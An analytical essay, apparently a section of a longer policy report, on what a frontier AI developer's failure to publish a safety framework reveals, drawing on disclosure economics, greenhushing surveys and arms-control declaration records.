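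A student guessing abstract numbers is in a very different position from a procurement officer who can ask colleagues. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, tested two features of real life that might help. They repeated the game without feedback, with two receivers for each sender. In one version the receivers could discuss their guesses in an online chat for up to a minute, and in another the sender was a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating. With either change, receivers still guessed too high on average when the sender stayed silent. The average guess after silence was 2.26 in the plain version, 2.23 with discussion and 2.19 with restaurants, while the hidden numbers averaged between 1.82 and 1.96.

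Montero and Sheth also found that only about two thirds of senders with a 3 revealed it, although receivers rated silence at little more than 2. Senders can therefore stay silent against their own interest, which the theory rules out.

Receivers may go wrong because they have to imagine what the sender would have done with each number it might have held. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) tried to make this reasoning easier by giving the sender two numbers and letting it reveal either, both or neither. When a sender reveals one number and hides the other, the receiver can see that it is choosing what to reveal, and should in theory conclude that the hidden number is a 1. Senders expected more suspicion and revealed 1s and 2s more often, 33.4% of the time compared with 16.5% in the game with one number. But receivers grew no more suspicious. In both games their guesses about hidden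 numbers stayed close to 3, as if the sender's decision to hide a number told them nothing about it. An AI developer that publishes flattering test results but no safety framework may benefit from the same mistake.

Film studios, for example, sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens. According to Jin and colleagues, the economists Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found that studios do this with their weaker films, and that filmgoers don't fully allow for it.

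A change to the earlier example shows what happens when the audience is only partly sceptical. Suppose outsiders settle halfway between the correct estimate and the naive one of 50. If every developer below some cutoff *t* stays silent, the silent ones really average *t*/2, so outsiders put them at *t*/4 + 25. A developer exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between publishing and silence, which means that

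*t* = *t*/4 + 25, so *t* ≈ 33

The bottom third of developers stay silent, and outsiders credit them with 33 points when their true average is about 17. A more careful observer who knows how trusting the others are should estimate about 17 rather than 0, because that trust gives some mediocre developers a reason to stay silent along with the worst.

### Whether a framework can be checked

This reasoning concerns verifiable disclosure, where the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Grossman's standard example is the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can confirm. A doctor can likewise disclose which medical school they attended, but the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too imprecise to check.

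Some statements in a safety framework are easier for outsiders to check than others. A reader can confirm immediately that the framework names capability thresholds, and can later confirm that a promised test report came out with a model. Outsiders cannot easily tell how hard the testers tried, or whether the company would hold back a profitable model. A rule against false statements can't cover a promise about a future model the way truth-in-advertising laws cover a claim about a product, because the promise isn't yet true or false.

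A developer with poor safety practices could also copy most of a good framework from those its competitors have published, and copying becomes easier as more frameworks are published.

Vague wording is a smaller problem, at least in theory. The buyers in Grossman's model would take xAI's statement that it "may utilize" certain thresholds in the weakest sense, that xAI might not use them. An observer who follows the unravelling argument would therefore give a framework made up of such sentences about as much credit as no framework.

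Milgrom adds that the buyer must be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something, which amounts to checking the statement "I have reported everything I know". A missing framework more or less meets this requirement, because anyone who searches properly will notice that it is missing, but an omission inside a published framework does not, because readers don't know which tests the company ran and left out. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no better than the weakest fact reported.

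*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the market for AI systems, where suppliers can advertise good benchmark scores and say less about limitations and safety risks. The paper's experiment suggests that incomplete information is still useful if it is reliable. Participants chose from ten AI systems to help with a task. Showing them each system's accuracy but not its data quality improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. However, the experimenters decided what to show, so participants never had to wonder why a seller had left something out.

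Outside auditors could make more of a framework checkable, though they would sometimes be wrong. Economists have disagreed about whether unravelling survives when certification is unreliable. De and Nabar argued in 1991 that it does not, because some sellers will always receive the wrong grade. *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* argues in reply that good and bad sellers can still separate completely once the model explicitly includes the buyer's decision to buy. The argument could therefore still hold with imperfect audits.

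Grossman suggests a warranty as another way around the problem. Buyers can't inspect how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see when it breaks down, so the manufacturer can guarantee it against breakdowns. An AI developer could similarly agree to pay for the damage if its model contributed to a specified kind of incident. This promise would be meaningful for losses the company could afford, but would mean little for the most extreme risks that frameworks address, because no company could pay for the damage.

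### Cheap talk and costly signals

A framework is cheap talk to the extent that nobody can check it. Montero and Sheth point out that standard models of cheap talk allow a firm to lie about what it knows. If a careless developer could write a reassuring sentence as easily as a careful one, and would gain as much from it, the sentence is no evidence of which kind of developer wrote it.

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how an act can be informative even if it proves nothing directly. In his model, talented workers get more education to show employers their ability. Employers can infer ability from a degree, even if they don't care what the worker studied, because less able workers need more effort to get one.

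The same test applies to AI developers. Suppose any developer gains 10 units, in contracts and goodwill, by looking careful, and loses 1 unit by publishing a document, whatever its actual practices. Careful and careless developers will both publish, so readers can't tell them apart. Now suppose developers can make a binding promise to hold back any model that fails a safety test. A careful developer might lose 4 units by promising, because its models seldom fail, and a careless one 15. Only the careful developer will promise, so outsiders can conclude that a developer that declines is careless. But if looking careful is worth only 3 units, neither will promise, and outsiders learn nothing from a refusal. Outsiders therefore learn most from silence when a developer's customers and regulators care about safety.

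*Decoding Intentions*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI policy. It defines a costly signal more broadly than Spence's model implies, as any statement or action that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. It distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind of signal | How the cost arises | CSET's examples for AI | Closest equivalent in a safety policy |
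|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Breaking a public commitment is embarrassing or worse | Policy statements, public commitments to test models | A promise to halt at a threshold |
| Sunk costs | The sender accepts the cost from the start | Licensing, registration, large investments in testing facilities | The staff and computing power that the promised tests need |
| Installment costs | The sender keeps paying in future | Sustained verification, accounting for the use of chips in data centres | Regular risk reports and repeated outside reviews |
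| Reducible costs | The sender pays up front but can earn some of it back | More interpretable models, work on standards | Test methods that later satisfy a customer or regulator |

Publishing a framework is mainly a way for a developer to commit itself, and the commitment is only as strong as the penalty for breaking it. In the example above, if the penalty were 3 units, the careless developer would promise too and back out when a model failed. The developers that weakened their pledges to pause evidently thought the penalty was bearable.

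Sunk costs are harder to fake, but outsiders seldom see the testing team behind a published framework, so the framework is good evidence of that spending only if the developer lets someone inspect the work. Installment costs seem more promising, because outsiders can tell when a developer falls behind schedule. They would notice, for instance, if one of Anthropic's regular risk reports failed to appear. Reducible costs can separate developers too, provided that the careful ones recover more. A company gets some of its money back if it uses its tests to find faults before its customers do, but not if it built them for show.

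Holding back a finished model costs a developer more than promising to do so. DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, recounts how Anthropic published a 244-page system card in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its abilities in cyberattack. Anthropic instead gave access to a selected group of technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences. A framework alone could not have shown that Anthropic was willing to give up the sales a general release would have brought. Still, the true cost is hard to estimate, because announcing that a model is too capable to release is also good advertising for it. CSET warns that companies may think about such costs differently from governments, so an official may misjudge what a commitment is worth to the company that made it.

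### What silence would prove if every condition held

If all the conditions for unravelling held, an observer could infer from the absence of a published policy that a developer had no safety practice. Any developer with a practice to show would have shown it, so P(silence | practice) would be zero and the likelihood ratio would be infinite. Even an observer who began 90% confident that a developer had a safety practice would have to drop to zero if an adequate search found no policy. Governments would not need to require publication, because a ban on false statements would be enough to produce full disclosure.

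Observers could still draw a conclusion only about what the missing document could have shown. Grossman's buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what they know, and what they know may rule out the worst possible case. Mistral does some safety testing, so the worst observers could assume is that it has no fixed rule about which result would stop a release. If a developer had published nothing, they could assume that it does no safety work at all.

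Safety frameworks do worst on the condition that a careless sender can't fake one. This weakens silence as evidence of carelessness, as well as publication as evidence of care. In the apple market, a seller with an empty box stays silent because it has no alternative. A careless AI developer could publish a vague framework within weeks and escape suspicion, so poor practice doesn't fully explain why it would stay silent. It may care little what readers of such documents think, or it may object to the format, as Mistral says it does. A careful developer could stay silent for either reason.

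## Why a careful developer might stay silent

Unravelling stops early if any of its conditions fails, and economists have worked out who stays silent in each case. If publishing is expensive for every developer, the silent ones are still the worst. But if developers are protecting a lead over a rival, or already have an excellent reputation, some of the best may stay silent too.

### When publishing has a price

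Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure to the argument. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) explains that economists usually take this cost to be either the expense of making a claim credible or the harm done when regulators, customers or competitors use the information.

Take the developers from the earlier example, with safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and suppose that publishing costs each of them 10 points. If everyone below a cutoff *t* stays silent, outsiders put the silent developers at *t*/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way, so

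*t* − 10 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20

The bottom fifth stay silent, and outsiders correctly estimate their average score at 10.

If "careful" means a score above 50, every careful developer still publishes at this cost, so silence still proves that a developer is careless. Developers stay silent when they score below twice the cost, so the cost has to exceed 25 points before any careful developer does. At 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent. That includes all the careless developers and a fifth of the careful ones, so silence is five times as likely from a careless developer as from a careful one. At 50 points nobody publishes, and outsiders learn nothing from silence.

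The excuse for silence can be weaker when developers with elaborate testing programmes have more to give away than those with thin ones, though such a developer might cite this in its defence. Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure is still possible if every sender would do at least as well by publishing as by being taken for the worst. Suppose each developer loses a tenth of its score by publishing. A developer with 5 points would keep 4.5, which is more than the 0 outsiders would assign it for silence, so it publishes, and so does everyone else. In this example, unravelling still happens as long as each developer loses less than half its score.

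### When there may be nothing to show

Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) considered senders who may have no evidence to disclose and cannot prove that they have none. A sender with bad evidence can then pretend to have none.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a quarter of senders have no evidence. Informed senders hide if their quality is below a cutoff *t*, which must equal the average quality of everyone who is silent. With *q* as the share of senders who have no evidence, the solution is

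*t* = √*q* ÷ (1 + √*q*)

For *q* = 0.25, senders hide results below one third. Of 100 senders, 25 have nothing to show, 25 hide a result, and 50 disclose. Half of the silent senders are therefore hiding something. If careful senders are those above 0.5, a quarter of them are silent, compared with three quarters of the careless ones, so silence is three times as likely from a careless sender as from a careful one (a likelihood ratio of 3).

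A small share of senders with no evidence can make it possible for many others to hide theirs. If only 5% of senders had no evidence, the cutoff would still be about 0.18, and the senders hiding evidence would outnumber those without any by more than three to one.

Bertomeu and colleagues treat a lack of evidence as an infinite disclosure cost, and outsiders don't know which senders face it. Publishing costs and missing evidence together cause more silence than either does alone. With a publishing cost of 10 points and a quarter of senders lacking evidence, the cutoff on the 100-point scale rises to about 44, and 58% of all senders are silent. When the researchers fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found strong support for costs that vary between firms and that investors cannot see. A good company with an unusually high cost may therefore stay silent too, even if most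 companies could publish at low cost.

A developer may be unsure how dangerous its models are, but that is a poor excuse for a missing framework, because it still knows whether it has one. If it has never tested for severe risks, the safety practice is missing, just as an observer fears. The excuse works better for a company that builds nothing near the frontier and so has little to write a framework about.

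### When the audience is uncertain

Unravelling also assumes that every sender knows what its audience wants to hear. In *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the economists Philip Bond and Yao Zeng argue that when a sender doesn't know this and dislikes risk, silence may be the safest choice. A politician deciding whether to release old tax returns, for example, may not know whether voters would prefer to see a high income, as a sign of success, or a low one, as an excuse for having paid little tax.

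An AI developer could face the same problem with the strictness of its safety rules. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 100, and the reader is equally likely to be a regulator, who values a policy at its strictness *s*, or a customer annoyed by refusals, who values it at 100 − *s*. A developer at 90 that publishes will get either 90 or 10, and one at 10 faces the same gamble. If both stay silent, each kind of reader averages over the two extremes and values them at about 50. A developer at 55 would get 55 or 45 by publishing, so silence hardly reduces its risk, and it will publish for even a small benefit. The silent developers are then the ones at the extremes, and may include the strictest in the industry.

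Some evidence from other industries fits this pattern. Bond and Zeng cite Luca and Smith, who found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools were the most likely. Other researchers found that restaurants with the best hygiene ratings didn't display them.

Companies adjust what they publish to their audience. University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* describes research on electric utilities that under-reported their environmental progress. Utilities with low profits were more likely to under-report in deregulated states, where market pressure was stronger and investors might have resented the expense. Growing companies, and those that needed a regulator's approval for a new project, were more likely to exaggerate their progress. An AI company could likewise describe strict safeguards to a regulator and say little about them to investors.

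### When the best do not bother

The business schools and restaurants could also be countersignalling, where the best senders skip a signal that mediocre ones need. *Too cool for school* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) illustrates this with a job interview. Applicants have a productivity of 400, 700 or 900, and the lowest and highest types are equally common. Medium and high applicants got good grades at school, while low applicants didn't and would suffer heavily for lying about it. The interviewer will also hear from each applicant's former boss. Low applicants expect a bad reference, high applicants expect a good one, and medium applicants have an even chance of either.

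Suppose the interviewer believes that only medium applicants mention their grades. A medium applicant who mentions their grades is valued at 700. One who keeps quiet will look like a low or a high applicant, depending on the reference, and can expect (400 + 900)/2 = 650, so mentioning grades is better. A high applicant gets 900 by keeping quiet and only 700 by mentioning grades. The interviewer's belief turns out to be correct, and both the high and the low applicants stay silent.

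References needn't be perfectly reliable for this to work. If a quarter of high applicants get a bad reference and a quarter of low applicants get a good one, a high applicant can expect 712.5 from silence, still slightly more than 700. In a 1995 experiment, Feltovich and colleagues had people play such a game with and without the extra information. High types at first played almost identically in both versions, but with experience they often skipped the signal when there was extra information and almost never did when there wasn't.

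Countersignalling is a poor explanation for silence among AI developers at present. It depends on outsiders having another good source of information, but they have little independent evidence of how developers manage severe risks. The best-known developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also publish frameworks, whereas under countersignalling the most trusted developers would leave publishing to others. Countersignalling might be a better explanation if independent inspectors graded every developer and outsiders found a good grade more persuasive than a published framework.

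### When silence or speech can lead to court

*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) studies companies that face lawsuits for concealing bad news. In 2012 the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. Many managers who fear such penalties will report bad news before someone else does, and investors can then treat silence as a good sign.

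Suppose 80 of 100 companies have had no serious problem and 20 have, and fear of a fine makes 15 of the 20 admit it. Of the 85 silent companies, 80 are sound, so a silent company has a 94% chance of being sound, compared with 80% for all companies. A sound company therefore gains little by proving that it is sound, and may decide that the proof isn't worth the expense. Marinovic and Varas find that litigation risk discourages managers from disclosing good news in this way. In their model, a manager whose company is moderately undervalued stays silent, and discloses good news only when the undervaluation is severe.

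Silence can't be a perfect sign of health, because troubled companies can stay silent too. If investors fully rewarded silence, those companies would have more reason to hide their problems. In the model, troubled companies therefore disclose bad news only some of the time.

This reasoning applies better to accidents than to safety frameworks. If a company would be punished for hiding a serious incident, and whistle-blowers might expose it, the absence of an incident report is mildly reassuring. A published framework would be good news, so its absence is not reassuring unless some penalty would have forced the company to admit that it had no safety practice.

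Publishing a safety policy can also create legal risk. If a company breaks a published promise, a plaintiff can quote it against the company, which gives lawyers a reason to advise against making one. The risk is greatest for a company that expects to fall short, but a careful company may also worry that a court will misread an ambitious promise.

### Companies that hide their climate work

Companies' environmental policies offer a way to check whether organisations keep good practices quiet. "Greenhushing" means deliberately saying little about environmental work that a company is doing. South Pole, a climate consultancy that also develops carbon credits, surveyed 1,200 large companies with net-zero targets (The Japan Times, 2022). Most of the companies had set science-based targets to help them reach net zero, but 23% did not plan to publicise them.

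South Pole's *Survey finds that most companies across nearly all sectors are going quiet* (2024) reports on a later survey of 1,400 companies. Although 81% thought communicating about net zero helped their bottom line, 58% of those that found this no easier than before planned to do less of it. Meanwhile, 76% of all the companies surveyed said they were increasing their budgets for meeting their targets. Well over half of the companies that admitted to greenhushing cited changing regulations, according to Grist, and some cited insufficient data or a lack of guidance on how to describe their work. Oil companies and environmental service companies both often cited investor scrutiny.

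American companies reported something similar in 2025. EcoVadis (2025), which sells sustainability ratings, found that 87% had maintained or increased their spending on sustainability. ESG Post's *87% of U.S. firms sustain or boost sustainability spending in 2025* adds that nearly a third of the 400 executives surveyed, all at companies with revenues above $1 billion, said they were investing more but communicating less.

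These figures are self-reported, and nobody checked whether the silent companies were doing the work. NewClimate Institute, a research organisation, makes this objection to South Pole's surveys. In its own detailed reviews of more than 70 corporate climate strategies, it found no sign of greenhushing and instead found companies withdrawing weak claims. Danone, for instance, dropped carbon-neutrality claims for brands such as Evian while publishing more specific methane targets. However, the institute defines greenhushing as a retreat from transparent, well-supported communication, and its reviews could easily miss plans that companies never published.

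Hulbert (2026) reports in *Sounds of silence* that researchers at five universities found greenhushing at up to a quarter of firms. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) compared internal environmental work with external reporting at 1,512 companies from 2003 to 2022. Reporting rose with internal work up to a point, but fell among the most active companies.

According to the study, outside scrutiny sometimes goes against a good company, and a company that people already trust has little to gain from it. As a rough calculation using the study's model, suppose a well-run company passes scrutiny half the time and a badly run one a quarter of the time. If the public gives a well-run company a 30% chance of being well run, scrutiny raises that to about 34% on average. If the public already gives it 90%, scrutiny raises that to only 90.2% on average, a gain that may not be worth the trouble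 of publishing.

The survey figures suggest that around a quarter of organisations with a good practice might keep it quiet. If AI developers behaved the same way, P(silence | practice) would be about 0.25. A ratio of 3 would then require about 75% of careless developers to be silent. But climate reporting is much older and more standardised than AI safety reporting, so the share of careful AI developers that stay silent could be much higher.

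### When a warning also reaches a rival

A developer may stay silent because a safety disclosure can show rivals how advanced its research is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that may discover verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. The laboratory can either say nothing or publish a warning, which lets defenders patch software or tighten access. Only the laboratory knows whether its research is advanced. The warning proves only that the danger exists, but advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, so a rival that reads the warning may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up its own research.

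In Ding's numerical example, 20% of projects reveal a danger, and 70% of those projects belong to advanced laboratories. A rival that speeds up gains 10 units if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Once the danger is confirmed, the rival also loses 6 units by speeding up, half of them because of the extra risk of rushing into a known danger. Speeding up is then worthwhile only if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least 60%.

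If every laboratory that found a danger reported it, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would always speed up. But when the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 units and any other laboratory loses 1, so advanced laboratories would often keep quiet. For example, a laboratory might gain 4 units by warning, before the cost of preparing the report. If the rival then always sped up, only about 44% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would no longer want to speed up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, which keeps the advanced laboratories' share of warnings at 60%.

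The benefit of warning includes the laboratory's own interest in avoiding an accident and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or publicity. Ding compares a benefit of 4 units with one of 7, then adds a confidential channel that reaches defenders but not the rival. This channel reaches fewer defenders, and reporting through it reduces accident risk by 2 percentage points instead of 3.

| | Public warnings, benefit of 4 | Public warnings, benefit of 7 | Benefit of 4, with a confidential channel |
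|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger they have found | 18.2% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Other laboratories that report a danger they have found | 28.3% | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 60.6% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

In this example, a public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce risk on balance as long as the rival responds to fewer than 75% of them. Ding also proves more generally that warnings always reduce risk if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory will warn only when it expects the benefit to outweigh the danger from a faster rival. Outside rewards remove that guarantee,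 though a modest one can still help by prompting warnings that laboratories would have withheld.

In this model, silence is weak evidence about danger. When the benefit is 4 units and there is no confidential channel, 79% of laboratories that find a danger don't report it, so a laboratory's silence only lowers the chance that it has found one from 20% to about 16%. Among laboratories that have found a danger, advanced ones are more likely to stay silent.

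Ding's leading example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If he was right, publicity was part of the reward, and Ding's guarantee would not cover the warning. A week later, OpenAI expanded its own trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, which had been running since February. Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. However, OpenAI has responded to other news of progress, and reported starting work on a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

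The model explains why a developer would withhold a test result better than it explains why one would publish no framework. Rivals learn little about a developer's research from a general rule about what it would do at a threshold, but they learn a good deal from an announcement that one of its AI systems has crossed that threshold.

### When silence protects the weak

A company may also say little for security reasons, since describing how it protects its model weights could help a thief. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which disclosure by strong defenders creates a less obvious danger by revealing which defenders are weak.

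In the game, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses a major attack, a minor attack or no attack. The table shows what each side gets from each choice.

| Attacker's choice | Strong defender gets | Attacker gets against a strong defender | Weak defender gets | Attacker gets against a weak defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −2 | −10 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
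| No attack | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If the attacker knows nothing about the defender, it makes a minor attack, because that has an average payoff of 1.5, compared with 0.5 and 1 for its other two options. The defender then gets 2. Now suppose an AI adviser working for the defender can publish proof of the defender's strength. When the defender is strong, the adviser publishes the proof, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. The attacker therefore knows that a silent defender is weak and makes a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, although the disclosures were true and the adviser was trying to help.

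The same logic would apply to companies that publish proof of their own security. A strong company has no selfish reason to keep quiet, since publishing raises its payoff from 2 to 3. It would stay silent only to protect others, or because a binding rule kept everyone quiet. Mattsson and colleagues note that committing to silence before anyone knows who is strong would restore the better outcome. Without such a rule, security in this sense better explains silence from a weak company than from a strong one. A company worried about revealing sensitive details can leave them out and still publish a framework, as the eleven frameworks that mention weight security show.

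### Traces of a practice kept private

A company with no safety practice can claim any of these motives, so an observer should look for something that would be visible if the claimed motive were real.

| Possible reason for silence | Who stays silent | What an observer might find |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing would reveal commercial secrets | The worst, plus better developers with unusually high costs | A redacted version, or a full document shown to a regulator, auditor or large customer |
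| There is nothing to disclose | Developers without evidence, and weak ones hiding among them | No model near the frontier, and publication soon after releasing one |
| Audiences want different things | The strictest and the laxest | Fuller accounts given privately to each audience |
| A strong reputation makes a document unnecessary | The best and the worst | Favourable evidence from independent testers, while average competitors publish |
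| A promise could lead to lawsuits or public criticism | Developers whose promises attract the most scrutiny | Safety staff and budgets that keep growing, and silence that began after a new law or lawsuit |
| A rival would learn about research progress | Developers with a lead to protect | Confidential warnings to defenders, and publication once rivals have caught up |
| Attackers would learn who is weak | Everyone, if a rule binds them all | The rule itself, applied to strong and weak companies alike |

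Developers have put two of these reasons on record. The text they signed in Seoul allows them to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it shared details of unpatched vulnerabilities through coordinated disclosure, which gives the software's maintainers time to fix them. Neither case would justify publishing no framework at all. Mistral told AFP that the index's framework does not suit its approach. This reply is closest to the problem of uncertain audiences, since Mistral was rejecting the standard others used to judge it. Mistral did not mention secrecy, lawsuits or rivals in the reply.

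Evidence that a developer has filed a safety framework with a regulator can outweigh its public silence. Suppose silence has lowered the chance that a developer is careful to 25%, and an observer then asks whether a regulator holds its framework. If 60% of careful but silent developers have filed one, compared with 10% of careless ones, a yes is six times as likely for a careful developer and raises the chance to 67%. A no lowers it to about 13%. For Mistral, which signed the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office could answer that question without publishing any of the framework.

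## What arms control learned from missing and false declarations

For decades, governments have judged each other by missing documents. Under several arms-control agreements, they file declarations, which are formal reports of their weapons, materials or activities. Many file late or never, and a few have lied. Defectors, inspectors and new governments later revealed what some of them were hiding, so outsiders can compare those governments' filing records with what they actually did.

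A declaration gives inspectors a starting point. If a government lists nerve agent at two depots, inspectors can measure what is there, and the government can't easily explain away a third depot. Without a list, it could claim that it had planned to disclose the third. Compiling a declaration is also useful to the government itself. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, interviewed 53 experts on biological weapons reports, and many of the national delegations said that compiling the reports helped them understand what their own laboratories were doing.

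The agreements treat a missing report very differently.

| Agreement | Does a state have to report? | What happens if it doesn't | Who checks the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Its members disagree | It gets reminders | Nobody, formally |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | No, but the UN asks every state to | Nothing | Anyone who wants to, since the reports are public |
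| Nuclear safeguards | Yes | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can report it to the UN Security Council | IAEA inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it | Other members can demand an explanation or an inspection | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments most resemble the biological reports, since both are public promises with no penalty for breaking them. But a state that files no declaration may be hiding dangerous things it shouldn't have, while a developer that publishes no safety framework may not be taking precautions it should.

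### Reports on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. To make up for this, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year. They extended the reports from four subjects to eight in 1991 and cut them back in 2011. A government now fills in six forms on its laboratories and defence research, disease outbreaks, scientific publications, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. It can mark any form "Nothing to declare" on the cover page.

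Shearer and colleagues note that 2021 was the first year in the treaty's history in which more than half its members filed reports. The number of reports reached a record 113 in 2024. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) says that 108 of the 189 members, or 57%, had filed in 2025 by 12 September, and that the unit expected a new record.

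The unit is a small UN office that collects the reports and helps governments prepare them. At a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), its chief said that officials often don't understand the forms, lack staff or time, or have no legal power to demand information from other ministries. The unit has run 55 training events since 2022, and the number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. A government that needed only training to file probably wasn't hiding a weapons programme.

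A member's first report under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the hardest, because later ones can start from the previous year's. Shearer and colleagues found that 88 of the 128 members that first filed in 2020 or earlier filed in at least half of the years that followed. The BWC Implementation Support Unit accepts reports after the April deadline, and its *How to submit* calls a late report "much better than failing to make a submission at all".

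Lack of capacity is a fairly innocent explanation for a government's missing declaration, since a government without the staff to fill in six forms is unlikely to be running a secret weapons programme. The same explanation is worrying from an AI developer, because a developer with nobody to write a safety framework may also have nobody to test its models.

Some governments also see little point in reporting. At a 2024 workshop, the unit polled about 60 of the officials responsible for the treaty in their countries. Only 7% regularly read other countries' reports, and 59% rarely or never did. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) suggests that uncertainty about what the reports achieve may discourage governments from filing them.

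Secrecy affects what governments report and who may read it more than whether they file a report at all. About 65% of the reports filed by August 2025 were open only to other members. People interviewed by Shearer and colleagues said some governments may have forgotten that their reports are restricted, because they chose the setting years ago and never revisited it. The interviewees were more worried about deliberate omissions. They thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything not already available elsewhere.

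Not filing a declaration can't be strong evidence of a hidden weapons programme, even if every member with a programme fails to file, because so many members without one don't file either. Suppose 5 of the 189 members have a hidden programme and all 5 are among the 81 that had not filed by September 2025. A member that had not filed would then have a 5 in 81 chance of having a programme, or about 6%, compared with about 3% for any member. If hidden programmes were equally common among members that file, not filing would be no evidence of one.

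The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that keep the Biological Weapons Convention's official documents, and it submitted reports from the first exchange in 1987. But soon after signing the treaty in 1972, it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed biological weapons and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people nearby, and the authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

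Other governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States then pressed Moscow for access, and in January 1991 their experts visited four institutes. Their hosts denied any weapons work, but the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Russia acknowledged it in that year's report, using a form for past programmes that members had added in 1991. Western governments thought the account was incomplete.

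A state running such a programme had good reason to file, because a report with harmless contents attracted less attention than a missing one and nobody was assigned to check it. A count of reports would have ranked the Soviet Union among the treaty's more open members. The unit's chief warned in 2025 that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification".

Members have discussed firmer measures for years without agreeing on any. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* describes how procedural deadlock stopped a working group from adopting a substantive report in 2025. The group's August 2026 session also ended with only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

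### Nothing to declare

The UN set up its Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after Iraq had built up a large arsenal and invaded Kuwait. Each year the UN asks every member state to list its imports and exports of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons. Many states buy and sell none. If they didn't reply, nobody could tell them apart from states hiding a purchase, so the UN asks them for a nil report, a declaration that there is nothing to declare. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), a circular from the UN's disarmament office, says nil reports are important because they make a truly global picture possible.

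States have mostly stopped filing nil reports. Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin (2022) found in *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* that nil reports averaged 59% of submissions in 2000–2003 but made up only 10% for 2020. Total submissions also fell, from 124 in 2001 to about 40 twenty years later. UNIDIR warned in *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022) that this could be the lowest level in the register's 30 years.

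Applying the two percentages to 124 and 41 reports gives a rough idea of what happened.

| | 2001 | Two decades later |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 124 | 41 |
| Nil reports | about 73 | about 4 |
| Reports of actual imports or exports | about 51 | about 37 |

Reports listing transfers fell by roughly a quarter, while nil reports, which declare that a state had no transfers, almost disappeared. If as many states had nothing to declare as before, about 70 of the roughly 150 states that did not report would once have sent a nil report. Although these states' arms transfers may not have changed, an observer can no longer tell them from states with something to hide.

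UNODA estimates that the register still captures around 90% of the arms trade by volume, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. Participation has recovered somewhat, to 71 reports in 2024 and 75 in 2025. But these totals don't help an observer who wants to know about one small state that has stopped reporting.

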